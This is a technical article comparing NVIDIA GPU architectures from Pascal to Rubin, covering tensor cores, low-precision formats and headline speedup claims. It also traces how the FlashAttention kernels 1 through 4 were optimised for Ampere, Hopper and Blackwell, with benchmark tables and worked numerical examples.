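The FP32 column gives figures for ordinary floating-point units. The Blackwell rows describe one GPU in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. The B200, a version for eight-GPU servers, is about a tenth slower and uses 1,000 W, according to the slides in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. Turing's data-centre card, the T4, was a small inference chip, so it doesn't belong in this line of flagships.

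### Pascal (2016)

Pascal made FP16 faster on the ordinary floating-point units. NVIDIA's white paper on the P100 describes a paired instruction that performs two FP16 operations at once, so FP16 code could run up to twice as fast as FP32 code. To benefit, a program had to store its data in FP16, and the people training the model had to check that it still learned. NVIDIA argued that neural networks are naturally resilient to small errors, citing dropout, a common training method that switches off random parts of the network so that it doesn't rely on any one of them.

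Pascal also introduced NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. It moved 160 gigabytes per second, five times as much as PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. A program can use NVLink to read another GPU's memory directly, which makes it easier to spread a model over several chips. Blackwell's version moves 1,800 gigabytes per second.

### Volta (2017)

NVIDIA introduced the tensor core in Volta to spread the energy used by each instruction over many operations. Patel and Chen (2025) report in *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* that the company added it only a few months before finalising the chip's design.

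Each tensor core in the V100 multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of FP16 numbers per cycle and adds the result to a third matrix in FP32 (NVIDIA, 2017). That takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at 1.53 billion cycles per second, which gives the 125 trillion operations per second in the table.

The new instruction was awkward to use. Eight threads had to hold the matrices in their registers in an interleaved pattern, so a kernel copied each tile from shared memory into registers, multiplied it and copied the result back. The threads waited for one another at each step. NVIDIA built this work into new versions of cuBLAS and cuDNN, and helped the developers of frameworks such as Caffe2 and MXNet to use them.

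Programs that stayed in FP32 gained much less. In NVIDIA's tests with cuBLAS, FP32 matrix multiplication ran up to 1.8 times as fast on the V100 as on the P100. With FP16 inputs and FP32 totals, the V100 ran more than nine times as fast as the P100 did in FP32.

### Turing (2018)

Turing's tensor cores added INT8, INT4 and a matrix instruction that a warp of 32 threads carries out together. Patel and Chen say INT4 arrived too early. Four years passed before researchers had quantisation methods that could use it to serve language models, and by then NVIDIA had dropped INT4 from Hopper's new matrix instructions.

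### Ampere (2020)

The A100's tensor cores do twice as much work per SM in each cycle as the V100's. It also has 108 SMs instead of 80 and a slightly slower clock, so its peak rate for 16-bit numbers is 2.5 times the V100's. TF32 let people who trained in FP32 use the tensor cores, and NVIDIA (2020) noted that switching from TF32 to FP16 or BF16 took a few lines of code and doubled the peak rate.

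Ampere also introduced structured sparsity, which requires at least two of every four neighbouring weights to be zero. For the weights 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, the program stores only 0.9 and −0.4 with their positions, and the tensor core uses the positions to pick the two matching inputs. It performs two multiplications, but NVIDIA counts four in its sparse rate.

A normally trained network does not have zeros in this pattern, so developers have to remove half the weights after training and then train the rest for longer. NVIDIA reported virtually no loss of accuracy in dozens of networks for vision, translation and language modelling. Using sparsity to speed up training was still a research problem.

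Ampere added asynchronous copies, which let a kernel copy data from HBM directly into shared memory while it computes. On Volta, this data passed through registers, which the tensor core instructions also needed. To use asynchronous copies, the programmer has to split the old waiting step into separate signal and wait steps. Threads still have to calculate the address of every piece they copy.

### Hopper (2022)

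In its H100 announcement, NVIDIA (2022) attributed the chip's roughly sixfold gain in peak rate over the A100 to four factors. The H100 has 1.22 times as many SMs, each of its tensor cores does twice as much per cycle, its clock is about 1.3 times as fast, and FP8 doubles the rate again. Code that stays in a 16-bit format gets only the first three, a gain of about 3.2 times.

Software has to determine where FP8 is safe to use. NVIDIA's Transformer Engine, which combines software and tensor core features, uses the statistics of each layer's output to choose between FP8 and a 16-bit format for the next step and to calculate the scale factor.

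NVIDIA's specification lists the same FP8 rate whether the running total is in FP16 or FP32, but Patel and Chen report that in practice the "FP32" total has only 22 bits, including 13 for the mantissa. A sum of ones would stop growing at 16,384 in such a format, compared with 16.8 million in true FP32. Programmers who need the accuracy therefore regularly move partial sums to the ordinary FP32 units, which takes time the peak rate doesn't include.

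Hopper has a copy engine called the Tensor Memory Accelerator. One thread describes a tile by its shape and position, and the engine works out the addresses and moves the data, leaving the other threads free. The engine is slow to start, so ordinary asynchronous copies are better for small pieces. Programmers can also group up to 16 thread blocks on neighbouring SMs into a cluster. NVIDIA estimates that blocks in a cluster can share data about seven times as fast by reading each other's shared memory as by going through HBM. The copy engine can also deliver one tile to several of these blocks with a single read.

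On Hopper, matrix multiplication also became asynchronous. A group of 128 threads starts the operation, and the tensor cores can read their inputs directly from shared memory. On Ampere, the chip locked the registers involved until each multiplication finished, so a kernel could not load the next tile in the meantime. The delay was short, but tensor cores had become fast enough for it to matter. On Hopper, the programmer decides when to wait and must ensure that nothing reads a result too early.

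### Blackwell (2024)

A Blackwell GPU consists of two large chips that work as one, with 208 billion transistors to the H100's 80 billion. Blackwell added support for FP6 and FP4, including MXFP4 and NVFP4. According to Triton's *Blocked-Scaled Matrix Multiplication*, it has an instruction that applies the block scales and multiplies in one step. A kernel that converted NVFP4 numbers back to a longer format before multiplying them would lose much of the benefit of the shorter format.

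Hopper kernels ran short of registers because the running totals of matrix multiplications took up so many. Blackwell relieves the shortage by holding those totals in a separate tensor memory, which has 128 rows of 512 four-byte cells in each SM. The programmer has to reserve and release this memory and copy results out of it before doing anything else with them. Each warp can reach only a quarter of the rows, so softmax or any other step that follows the multiplication needs four warps to cover them all.

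The other major change is the pairing of thread blocks. Hazy Research (2025), a group at Stanford, describes a pair as two blocks of the same cluster that run on the same SM or on adjacent ones. When a pair multiplies two matrices, the SMs share one input and each loads half of it. Patel and Chen say this let Blackwell double its tensor core speed without increasing each SM's shared memory.

Starting a multiplication took eight threads on Volta, 32 on Ampere and 128 on Hopper. Colfax Research notes that a single thread is enough on Blackwell, even when two blocks do the work.

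In Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA raised the FP4 rate by half. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025), it sacrificed INT8 performance to do so. The INT8 rate fell from about 5,000 trillion operations per second to a few hundred, less than the A100's 624. A model quantised to INT8 for an older GPU needs a different format to benefit from Blackwell Ultra.

### Rubin (2026)

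Rubin gains more speed from short formats than any earlier generation. FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 on Hopper and Blackwell and, by the figures on NVIDIA's current product page, 4.4 times as fast on Rubin.

| | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 10,000 | 35,000 | 3.5× |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5× |
| BF16 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6× |
| FP32 | 80 | 130 | 1.6× |
| Memory (TB/s) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4× |

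A kernel that multiplies in BF16 gets less than half of the advertised speedup on Rubin. Nearly all of the BF16 gain comes from Rubin's 224 SMs, about 1.5 times as many as the B200 has, so each SM does about as much BF16 work as one in the B200. The FP4 gain is also smaller when compared with Blackwell Ultra, at 2.3 times.

Rubin's other new feature is what NVIDIA calls adaptive compression, which raises the FP4 rate for inference to as much as 50,000 trillion operations per second. The product page marks that figure as sparse. It is 1.4 times the dense rate, while NVIDIA promised a doubling from Ampere's sparsity.

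NVIDIA says that code optimised for Blackwell will carry over to Rubin without a new programming model. This move should be easier for kernel writers than the one from Hopper to Blackwell, but people who train and quantise models have more to do, because most of the gain depends on using FP8 or FP4. Rubin also has faster units for computing exponentials, which attention requires.

After the launch, NVIDIA lowered Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from up to 22 terabytes per second to 19.2, and its NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 terabytes per second to 3. The product page doesn't list the power of a single GPU, but NVIDIA plans on 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2,500 W per GPU including its share of the power for everything else in the building.

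### Speed per transistor

Chips have also grown, and dividing by the number of transistors separates that growth from changes in design. For 16-bit formats, the peak rate per billion transistors is as follows, in trillions of operations per second:

| P100 | V100 | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.9 |

The rate per transistor rose about fourfold when NVIDIA moved matrix multiplication to dedicated circuits, then doubled with Hopper's larger tensor cores and faster clock. In BF16 it has been flat since then. Blackwell and Rubin are faster in BF16 because they have more transistors, and the rest of their gain comes from shorter formats. NVIDIA can still find large gains within a format, since Rubin more than doubled Blackwell's rates per transistor in FP8 and in FP4, where the rate rose from 48 to 104. These comparisons are rough,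 because the transistor count also includes caches and memory controllers, and a designer can take space from one unit to enlarge another.

### AMD and Google

Google adopted short formats earlier than NVIDIA. According to the Hot Chips tutorial, its first tensor processing unit (TPU) ran models in INT8 by about 2015, and its second added BF16 for training in 2017, three years before Ampere. The second TPU peaked at 46 trillion operations per second in BF16 but only 3 trillion in FP32, so there was little reason to train on it in FP32. AMD followed NVIDIA by about a year, with FP8 in the Instinct MI300X in 2023 and FP4 and FP6 in its CDNA 4 generation in 2025. Unlike on Blackwell, FP6 runs twice as fast as FP8 on CDNA 4. Patel and Chen attribute this to FP6 sharing circuits with FP4 on CDNA 4, whereas on Blackwell it appears to share them with FP8. A model that works in FP6 but not in FP4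 therefore runs faster than in FP8 on CDNA 4, while on Blackwell it only saves memory.

### Headline speedups

NVIDIA's comparisons between generations often change the format at the same time, or set a sparse rate against a dense one.

| NVIDIA's comparison | New chip | Old chip | Same format, both dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 is 12 times a P100 | FP16 | FP32 | 5.9 |
| A100 is 20 times a V100 | TF32, sparse | FP32 | 2.5 (FP16) |
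| H100 is 6 times an A100 | FP8 | FP16 | 3.2 (FP16) |
| Blackwell Ultra is 7.5 times an H100 | FP4 | FP8 | 2.5 (FP8) |
| Rubin at 50,000, Blackwell at 10,000 | FP4, sparse | FP4 | 3.5 |

NVIDIA usually states the formats, and comparing across formats can be fair to customers who switch. Someone who moved from training in FP32 on a P100 to FP16 on a V100 got access to a peak 12 times as high. Elsewhere on its site, NVIDIA describes the step from P100 to V100 as "over 5X", which compares FP16 on both GPUs.

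The claimed 20-times speedup for the A100 is harder to defend. According to NVIDIA's page on the Ampere architecture, TF32 provides up to that speedup with no code changes, but half of it comes from sparsity, which works only on pruned models.

Sparse rates have also been hard to reach in practice. Patel and Chen cite measurements in which individual sparse matrix instructions run twice as fast on Ampere and Hopper, but complete sparse kernels on Hopper fall far short of that. They blame the difficulty of pruning models without losing accuracy, poorly optimised library code, and the chip's power limit. They say most AI labs ignore the feature and work on quantisation instead. NVIDIA's accuracy tests predate today's large language models, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. The dense rate is the better guide to a chip's performance on an ordinary model.

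Some of NVIDIA's performance claims depend on more than the chip. On its H100 page, NVIDIA advertises training GPT-3 up to four times faster than on the A100, but the figure is a projection, and the H100 cluster also has a faster network. NVIDIA also projects that Rubin can train a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters using a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell.

### Peak rates and real work

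A dense peak is still an upper limit, because NVIDIA calculates it at the boost clock, which the chip may not sustain when it reaches its power limit. Epoch AI takes the performance figures in its database of more than 180 AI chips mainly from datasheets, so trends in that data are largely trends in peak rates.

Power ratings are limits too, and speed does not fall in proportion to power. NVIDIA estimated that a V100 held to 50–60% of its power limit could reach 75–85% of its maximum performance. Dividing peak rate by rated power is therefore a poor measure of the efficiency of a data centre that runs its chips below the limit.

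Memory speed limits some work far more than the arithmetic rate does. A model writing an answer for one user usually performs two operations per weight. At that ratio, Rubin's memory can supply FP8 weights for only about 38 trillion operations per second, or 0.2% of its FP8 peak. Serving many users at once raises that share, because the chip then uses each weight it reads for all of them. Until there are enough users to keep the tensor cores busy, Rubin's speedup over Blackwell in the same format is closer to the 2.4-fold increase in memory speed than to the 3.5-fold increase in tensor core speed.

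## Benchmarks of attention code on Ampere and Hopper

Programmers have rewritten FlashAttention, an open-source attention kernel, for each NVIDIA generation since Ampere, and its benchmarks show how far working code can fall short of a new chip's peak rate. The second version reached 73% of the A100's peak but only about 35% of the H100's. Programmers had to reorganise the code around Hopper's asynchronous units to reach 85% on the H100.

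### Tiling and online softmax

Before FlashAttention, programs usually computed attention in three separate steps. The first multiplied Q by Kᵀ and wrote the score matrix S to HBM. The second read S, applied softmax and wrote the weights P back. The third read P and multiplied it by V. S and P have N² entries each, while Q, K and V have N × d. In GPT-2, with N = 1,024 tokens and d = 64 numbers per query, S is 16 times as large as Q.

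In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) replaced these steps with a single kernel that works on small tiles and never writes S or P to HBM. Softmax makes this difficult because it needs the largest score in a row and the sum of the row's exponentials, and a kernel that has only one tile of the row has neither. Online softmax, an older technique, solves this by keeping running values of both and correcting them whenever a later tile contains a larger score.

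For each query, the kernel keeps the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials (ℓ) and the output (o). It starts with m at minus infinity and the other two at zero. When a tile brings new scores sᵢ with values vᵢ, the kernel calculates:

m′ = max(m, s₁, s₂, …)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) × ℓ + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′) × o + Σ e^(sᵢ − m′) × vᵢ

After the last tile, o / ℓ is the exact attention output. The kernel calculated the older terms relative to the old maximum m. Multiplying them by e^(m − m′) makes them relative to the new maximum m′, because e^(s − m) × e^(m − m′) = e^(s − m′).

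Suppose a query has scores of 1, 0 and 2 for the values 10, 20 and 30, and the last score falls in a second tile:

| | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| After tile 1 (scores 1 and 0) | 1 | 1.368 | 17.36 |
| After tile 2 (score 2) | 2 | 1.503 | 36.39 |

The correction factor in the second tile is e^(1 − 2), or 0.368. The output is 36.39 / 1.503 = 24.2, which is also the result of an ordinary softmax over all three scores.

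The saving in memory traffic depends on how much fits into shared memory. If it holds M numbers, the kernel needs about Nd/M blocks to cover K and V, and it reads all Nd numbers of Q for each block. The total is on the order of N²d²/M, compared with N² for the standard method. With 64 numbers per query, d² is 4,096, and 100 kilobytes of shared memory hold about 50,000 numbers in a 16-bit format, so d²/M is about 1/12. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can improve on this order of growth for every size of shared memory.

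The backward pass needs P again. Standard code saves P in HBM during the forward pass, whereas FlashAttention recalculates it tile by tile from Q, K and the saved values of m and ℓ. That means more arithmetic, but the kernel is still much faster. For the forward and backward passes of GPT-2 medium's attention on an A100, Dao and colleagues measured:

| | Standard | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
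| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The A100's HBM delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second, so moving 40.3 gigabytes takes at least 20 milliseconds. Many researchers had tried to speed up attention with approximations that need less arithmetic, but these were often no faster in practice. FlashAttention gives exact results and was still faster than those methods on texts of up to 512 tokens, though some of them were faster beyond about 1,000 tokens.

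### Dividing the work among threads

Once HBM traffic had fallen, the main problem was how the kernel split its work. The 2022 kernel reached 30–50% of the A100's peak throughput in the forward pass and 25–35% in the backward pass, while good kernels for plain matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) made three changes.

He first reduced the work assigned to each thread block. The original kernel used one thread block per attention head, which left much of the chip idle when there were few heads. For example, a batch of two long texts with 16 heads each occupied only 32 of the A100's 108 SMs. FlashAttention-2 also splits each head's queries among several blocks, which don't need to exchange data. Phil Tillet, the creator of Triton, had already done this in a Triton version of the kernel.

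Dao also changed how the warps in a block divide the work. In the original FlashAttention, each of four warps handled all of the block's queries but only a quarter of the keys and values. Each warp therefore had only a partial result for every query, and the warps had to write these results to shared memory, wait for each other and add them up. In FlashAttention-2, each warp takes a quarter of the queries and all the keys and values, so it can finish its rows of the output alone.

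The third change was to cut arithmetic outside the tensor cores. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores but only 19.5 trillion on its ordinary FP32 units, so an ordinary operation costs as much time as 16 matrix operations. The 2022 kernel divided its output by ℓ after every tile, while FlashAttention-2 divides once at the end, as in the formulas above. (Dao's paper prints the correction factor upside down, and so does the first version of the FlashAttention-3 paper.)

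FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as FlashAttention. On the A100, it reached 230 trillion operations per second in the forward pass, or 73% of the chip's peak, and up to 63% of the peak in the backward pass.

### The same code on an H100

The H100's peak rate in 16-bit formats is 3.2 times the A100's. When Dao ran FlashAttention-2 unchanged on the H100, it reached at most 335 trillion operations per second, about 1.5 times its best speed on the A100. He expected Hopper's new instructions to make it another 1.5 to 2 times faster. Five months later, Bikshandi and Shah (2023), in *A Case Study in CUDA Kernel Fusion*, rewrote the forward pass with those instructions and measured a gain of 20–50%.

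*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the old kernel reached 35% utilisation on the H100, compared with 80–85% for plain matrix multiplication. Part of the problem was Ampere's matrix instruction, which still works on Hopper but reaches only about two thirds of the tensor cores' peak, according to the accompanying blog post, also titled *FlashAttention-3*.

Softmax was the other big obstacle. For a 128 × 128 tile with 128 numbers per query, the multiplications take about 3,070 cycles with the old instruction, instead of 2,048 at peak speed, and the softmax exponentials take another 1,024. A kernel that runs the two steps one after the other can therefore reach at most 50% of the peak, and loading data, finding the largest scores and rescaling reduce that further.

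### Plain matrix multiplication on Hopper

Kernels for general matrix multiplication (GEMM) had already solved part of this problem. PyTorch's *Deep Dive on CUTLASS Ping-Pong GEMM Kernel* (2024) describes one of the fastest of these kernels on Hopper, which splits its threads into three groups of 128, one producer and two consumers.

The producer only moves data. One of its threads uses the copy engine to load a tile into shared memory as soon as a buffer there becomes free. When the tile arrives, a consumer starts matrix multiplications that read directly from shared memory, then releases the buffer so the producer can refill it. The consumers work on different output tiles and take turns using the tensor cores, so one can compute while the other writes its finished tile to HBM. Producer threads keep only 40 registers each, leaving 232 for each consumer thread.

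Giving warps fixed roles is a technique from around 2011. According to Colfax Research's *CUTLASS Tutorial*, Ampere's asynchronous copies made it less necessary, because the same warps could load one tile while multiplying another, as in FlashAttention-2. Fixed roles returned with Hopper because its copy engine needs few registers, the consumer warps don't have to load their own data, and a kernel can move registers from one group of warps to another while it runs.

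Colfax Research's example kernel overlaps copies with multiplication but reaches only about 65% of the peak in a 16-bit format. The fastest kernels also spread the thread blocks carefully over the chip and keep each block running for many tiles, to avoid the overhead of starting a block for every tile. This takes a lot of code. The source file for the ping-pong kernel has 619 lines, and PyTorch quotes a comment in CUTLASS that describes the coordination as "too much for human programmers to manage by hand".

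Attention is harder than plain matrix multiplication because a softmax sits between its two multiplications. A plain kernel adds all the products for an output tile into one running total and does other work only at the end. An attention kernel needs a softmax for every tile of keys before it can multiply that tile's weights by the values. It must also keep two sets of running totals in registers, and the first multiplication spreads its results across threads in a different pattern from the one the second needs. In his 2025 Hot Chips talk, Dao said that plain matrix multiplication was getting easier because the hardware helps, and then turned to kernels that combine it with other steps, such as the softmax in attention.

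### Overlapping softmax with multiplication

Shah and colleagues adapted the ping-pong schedule to attention. A producer group loads keys and values, and two consumer groups alternate. While one consumer group uses the tensor cores to finish the output for its current tile and calculate scores for the next, the other computes softmax. The programmer enforces the turns with barriers, where a group must wait for a signal. Without them, the hardware would still overlap some of the work, but less.

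The kernel also overlaps work within each group. A group starts two multiplications back to back, one for the next tile's scores and one for the current tile's output. As soon as the scores are ready, it begins their softmax while the tensor cores are still computing the output. However, the extra tile of scores has to stay in registers. A 128 × 128 tile in FP32 takes 64 kilobytes, a quarter of an SM's registers, which leaves less room for larger tiles.

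The blog post gives the speed after each step, for the forward pass in FP16 with 128 numbers per query and about 8,000 tokens:

| Kernel | Trillion operations per second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | 350 | 35% |
| With Hopper's matrix instruction and copy engine | 540–570 | 55–58% |
| With two alternating groups | 620 | 63% |
| With overlap inside each group | 640–660 | 65–67% |

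About two thirds of the gain came from the new instructions and copy engine, and the rest came from scheduling. In another test, the full kernel reached 661 trillion operations per second. Its speed fell to 570 without separate producers and to 582 without overlapping multiplication and softmax, so removing either one lost most of the gain from scheduling.

The first version of the paper, from July 2024, reported a top speed of 740 trillion operations per second, or 75% of the chip's peak. The version for that year's NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reported 842 trillion on the same chip. The speeds below are from the NeurIPS version, in trillions of operations per second, for the forward pass in BF16 on texts of 16,000 tokens. cuDNN contains NVIDIA's own attention kernel for Hopper.

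| Numbers per query | FlashAttention-2 | Triton | cuDNN | FlashAttention-3 | FlashAttention-3's share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 312 | 423 | 533 | 566 | 57% |
| 128 | 364 | 451 | 681 | 760 | 77% |
| 256 | 337 | 305 | 758 | 842 | 85% |

Utilisation rises with query size because larger queries mean more matrix work for each exponential. FlashAttention-3 matches plain matrix multiplication only for the largest queries. It also slows down on shorter texts. With 512 tokens and 128 numbers per query, it reached 482 trillion operations per second, while cuDNN reached 514.

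For long texts, NVIDIA's cuDNN library was only about 6–10% slower than FlashAttention-3. Its users got most of the improvement without writing a kernel, although they couldn't read or change its source code.

Most language models also use a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. The kernel can skip nearly half the tiles, but the uneven shape makes it harder to keep the whole chip busy. With the mask, speed fell from the 760 trillion operations per second in the table to 697 trillion, counting only the half of the work that remains.

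### FP8 and outliers

In FP8, FlashAttention-3 reached about 1,320 trillion operations per second with 256 numbers per query. That was 1.6 times its BF16 speed, but FP8 doubles the peak rate, so utilisation fell from 85% to 67%. FP8 speeds up the multiplications but not the exponentials. With 128 numbers per query, the multiplications and the exponentials would each take 1,024 cycles per tile, leaving no slack.

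FP8 also made the kernel more complicated. Hopper's 16-bit matrix instruction accepts inputs in two memory orders, but its FP8 instruction accepts only one. The kernel therefore has to transpose every tile of V inside shared memory and rearrange the first multiplication's results before reusing them.

To limit rounding errors, Shah and colleagues gave each block of Q, K and V its own scale factor. They also applied a Hadamard rotation with random sign flips to Q and K, which leaves QKᵀ unchanged. They tested this on random numbers in which 0.1% of the entries had a large extra term, to imitate the outliers in real models.

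| Method | Typical (root mean square) error |
|---|---|
| FP8, one scale per tensor | 0.024 |
| FP8, block scales only | 0.024 |
| FP8, rotation only | 0.0093 |
| FP8, block scales and rotation | 0.0091 |
| FP16 | 0.00019 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the rotation. The best FP8 result still has about 48 times the error of FP16, and a test on artificial numbers can't show whether a model would learn equally well with FP8. Shah and colleagues left the effects on large training runs to future work.

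### From one routine to a training run

The FlashAttention-3 benchmarks time attention alone on a single GPU. A training step also includes other layers, the optimiser and communication between chips. If attention takes 40% of the step, doubling its speed shortens the step by 20%.

Dao's measurements on eight A100s show the difference. FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast as its predecessor in tests of attention alone, but its effect on the training speed of GPT-style models was much smaller. The speeds are in trillions of operations per second for each GPU:

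| Model and text length | No FlashAttention | FlashAttention | FlashAttention-2 | Gain from version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 29% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 8% |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 29% |

The gains are larger for long texts because attention takes up more of the running time. True utilisation is below the 72% implied by the speed of 225 trillion operations per second, because Dao follows a common convention that counts all N² attention scores, including the half that the causal mask removes.

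The 2022 kernel had more effect on whole runs because it removed a much larger bottleneck. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium on eight A100s in 6.9 days, compared with 11.5 days for NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software, and the model was equally good at predicting text. They also used the extra speed to train the smaller GPT-2 on longer texts. Training on 4,000 tokens at a time took 3.6 days, while Megatron-LM took 4.7 days with 1,000 tokens, and the longer texts improved the model's predictions.

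The results for FlashAttention-3 apply only to Hopper. For Blackwell, Zadouri and colleagues had to write a new kernel.

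## Benchmarks of attention code on Blackwell

FlashAttention-2 runs on the B200 but gains little from the new chip, and FlashAttention-3 does not run on it at all. NVIDIA found that FlashAttention-4, the version written for Blackwell, was 3.6 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on texts of 32,768 tokens. FlashAttention-4 runs at about 1,600 trillion operations per second on such texts, so FlashAttention-2 must have reached about 450 trillion, or 20% of the B200's BF16 peak. On the H100, FlashAttention-2 had reached 364 trillion on texts half as long. The B200 therefore ran it only about 1.2 times as fast, although the chip's peak rate is 2.25 times the H100's.

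### Which unit limits the speed

Blackwell doubled the speed of the tensor cores in each SM but not that of shared memory or the exponential unit. Zadouri and colleagues give general formulas for the B200's roofline, in cycles for a tile of M queries and N keys with d numbers per query:

Multiplications: 4MNd / 8,192

Exponentials: MN / 16

Shared memory: 3MNd / 8,192

The last formula assumes that all three sizes are multiples of 128. On the B200, the exponentials take 128/d times as long as the multiplications (the second formula divided by the first). On Hopper, which has half the tensor core speed, the ratio is 64/d.

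| Numbers per query (d) | Exponentials, both chips | Multiplications, H100 | Multiplications, B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 2,048 |

With 128 numbers per query, a common size, the H100's exponential unit has 1,024 spare cycles per tile and the B200's has none. A larger tile doesn't help, because all three counts double for 256 queries.

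Zadouri and colleagues write in their introduction that exponentials and shared-memory traffic take 25–60% longer than the multiplications on Blackwell, and NVIDIA's article repeats that range for the exponentials alone. The excess is lower in the paper's cycle counts, at zero in the forward pass and 30% in the backward pass for 128 numbers per query.

### The forward schedule and tensor memory

FlashAttention-4 keeps the alternating schedule of FlashAttention-3. Each thread block handles two tiles of 128 queries, and a group of 128 threads computes softmax for each tile. The two groups take turns using the exponential unit.

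Tensor memory simplifies the softmax step. Hopper's tensor cores spread each row of scores over the registers of four threads, which had to exchange values to find the row's largest score. On Blackwell, the tensor cores write the scores to tensor memory, and each thread copies out one complete row of 128 scores. The thread finds the largest score, computes the weights and writes them back to tensor memory, where the tensor cores read them for the multiplication by V. A third group of threads corrects the running output whenever the largest score changes, so the softmax threads don't have to.

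Registers are still scarce, because a row of scores fills 128 of a thread's 256 registers and the BF16 weights can take another 64. The kernel therefore writes back the first three quarters of the weights early, which frees registers and lets the multiplication by V begin before the softmax is complete.

Tensor memory is full as well. A 128 × 128 tile of scores in FP32 occupies 128 of its 512 columns, and so does a tile of outputs. Two tiles of each fill all 512 columns, so the kernel writes the weights over scores it has already read. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026) identifies this shortage as the main limit on further overlap. A third tile of queries would give the tensor cores more work to fill gaps, but tensor memory has no room for its scores.

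### Exponentials on ordinary arithmetic units

Overlapping the softmax with other work can hide its running time but can't reduce it. To reduce the load on the exponential unit, FlashAttention-4 computes some of the exponentials on the ordinary floating-point units, which would otherwise be partly idle.

The kernel first rewrites eˣ as a power of two, 2^(1.4427x), and splits the exponent into a whole number n and a fraction f between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only changes the exponent bits of a floating-point number, so one integer addition does it. For the rest, the kernel uses a polynomial, whose coefficients Zadouri and colleagues give in their blog post:

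2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For x = −1, the exponent is −1.4427, so n is −2 and f is 0.5573. The polynomial gives 1.47142, and dividing by four gives 0.36785. The true value of e⁻¹ is 0.36788. Both round to 0.3672 in BF16.

Zadouri and colleagues tested polynomials of three degrees on four million random inputs. These are the largest relative errors:

| Method | Before rounding | After rounding to BF16 |
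|---|---|---|
| Exponential unit | 0.000014% | 0.389% |
| Degree 3 | 0.0088% | 0.390% |
| Degree 4 | 0.00031% | 0.389% |
| Degree 5 | 0.000014% | 0.389% |

The degree-3 polynomial is about 600 times less accurate than the exponential unit, but rounding to BF16 introduces a far larger error that hides the difference. A kernel that needed FP32 weights, however, would have to use a degree-5 polynomial, which takes two more instructions per exponential.

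The kernel uses the polynomial for only 10–25% of the entries in each row. The polynomial takes longer than the exponential unit and needs extra registers, which the softmax threads don't have. Moving a fifth of the entries to the polynomial reduces the exponential unit's work on a 128 × 128 tile from 1,024 cycles to about 820.

### Fewer corrections to the running output

Online softmax corrects its running sum and output each time a tile brings a new largest score. FlashAttention-4 makes this correction only if the new score is large enough to make the weights more than 256 times as large as before. Otherwise, it keeps the old maximum.

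In the earlier example, the scores are 1, 0 and 2 and the values are 10, 20 and 30. After the first tile, m is 1, the sum of exponentials is 1.368 and the output is 17.36. The second tile's score of 2 is a new maximum, but its weight is only e^(2 − 1), or 2.718. Without any correction, the sum becomes 1.368 + 2.718 = 4.086 and the output 17.36 + 2.718 × 30 = 98.9. Dividing the output by the sum gives 24.2, as before.

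The result stays correct because softmax doesn't depend on which constant the kernel subtracts from a row, as long as the sum and the output use the same one. The kernel subtracts the maximum only to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and a factor of 256 doesn't risk overflow in BF16. Dao said in a Hot Chips talk that this cuts the number of corrections roughly tenfold, according to Lambda's *FlashAttention-4 gives the NVIDIA Blackwell platform its most optimized attention kernel yet*.

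### The backward pass

The backward pass recomputes the scores with one matrix multiplication and uses four more to find the gradients. For a 128 × 128 × 128 tile, these five multiplications take 2,560 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024. Shared memory is the bottleneck, at 3,328 cycles.

| Cycles per tile | One thread block | Paired thread blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading matrices for the tensor cores | 2,048 | 1,536 |
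| Writing the gradient of the scores | 256 | 256 |
| Exchanging half of that gradient with the partner | 0 | 384 |
| Writing and rereading the gradient of Q | 1,024 | 512 |
| Shared memory in total | 3,328 | 2,688 |
| Tensor cores | 2,560 | 2,560 |

The gradient of Q is slow to compute because each of the kernel's thread blocks keeps one set of keys and runs through all the queries, so it has only part of the gradient for each query. The block has to place every part in shared memory in FP32 and send it to HBM, where the chip adds it to the parts from other blocks.

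Paired blocks each load only half of one input matrix, which saves 512 cycles. The multiplication for the gradient of Q sums over the keys, which are divided between the two blocks. The blocks therefore exchange half of their score gradients, which takes 384 cycles, and each then computes complete sums for half of the queries. This halves both the traffic for the gradient of Q and the number of additions in HBM. With these changes, shared memory takes 5% longer than the tensor cores instead of 30%.

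Tensor memory also allows a better schedule. FlashAttention-3 kept its running totals in registers, which forced it to do most steps in order. FlashAttention-4 can run two multiplications left over from the previous tile while ordinary threads compute softmax for the current one.

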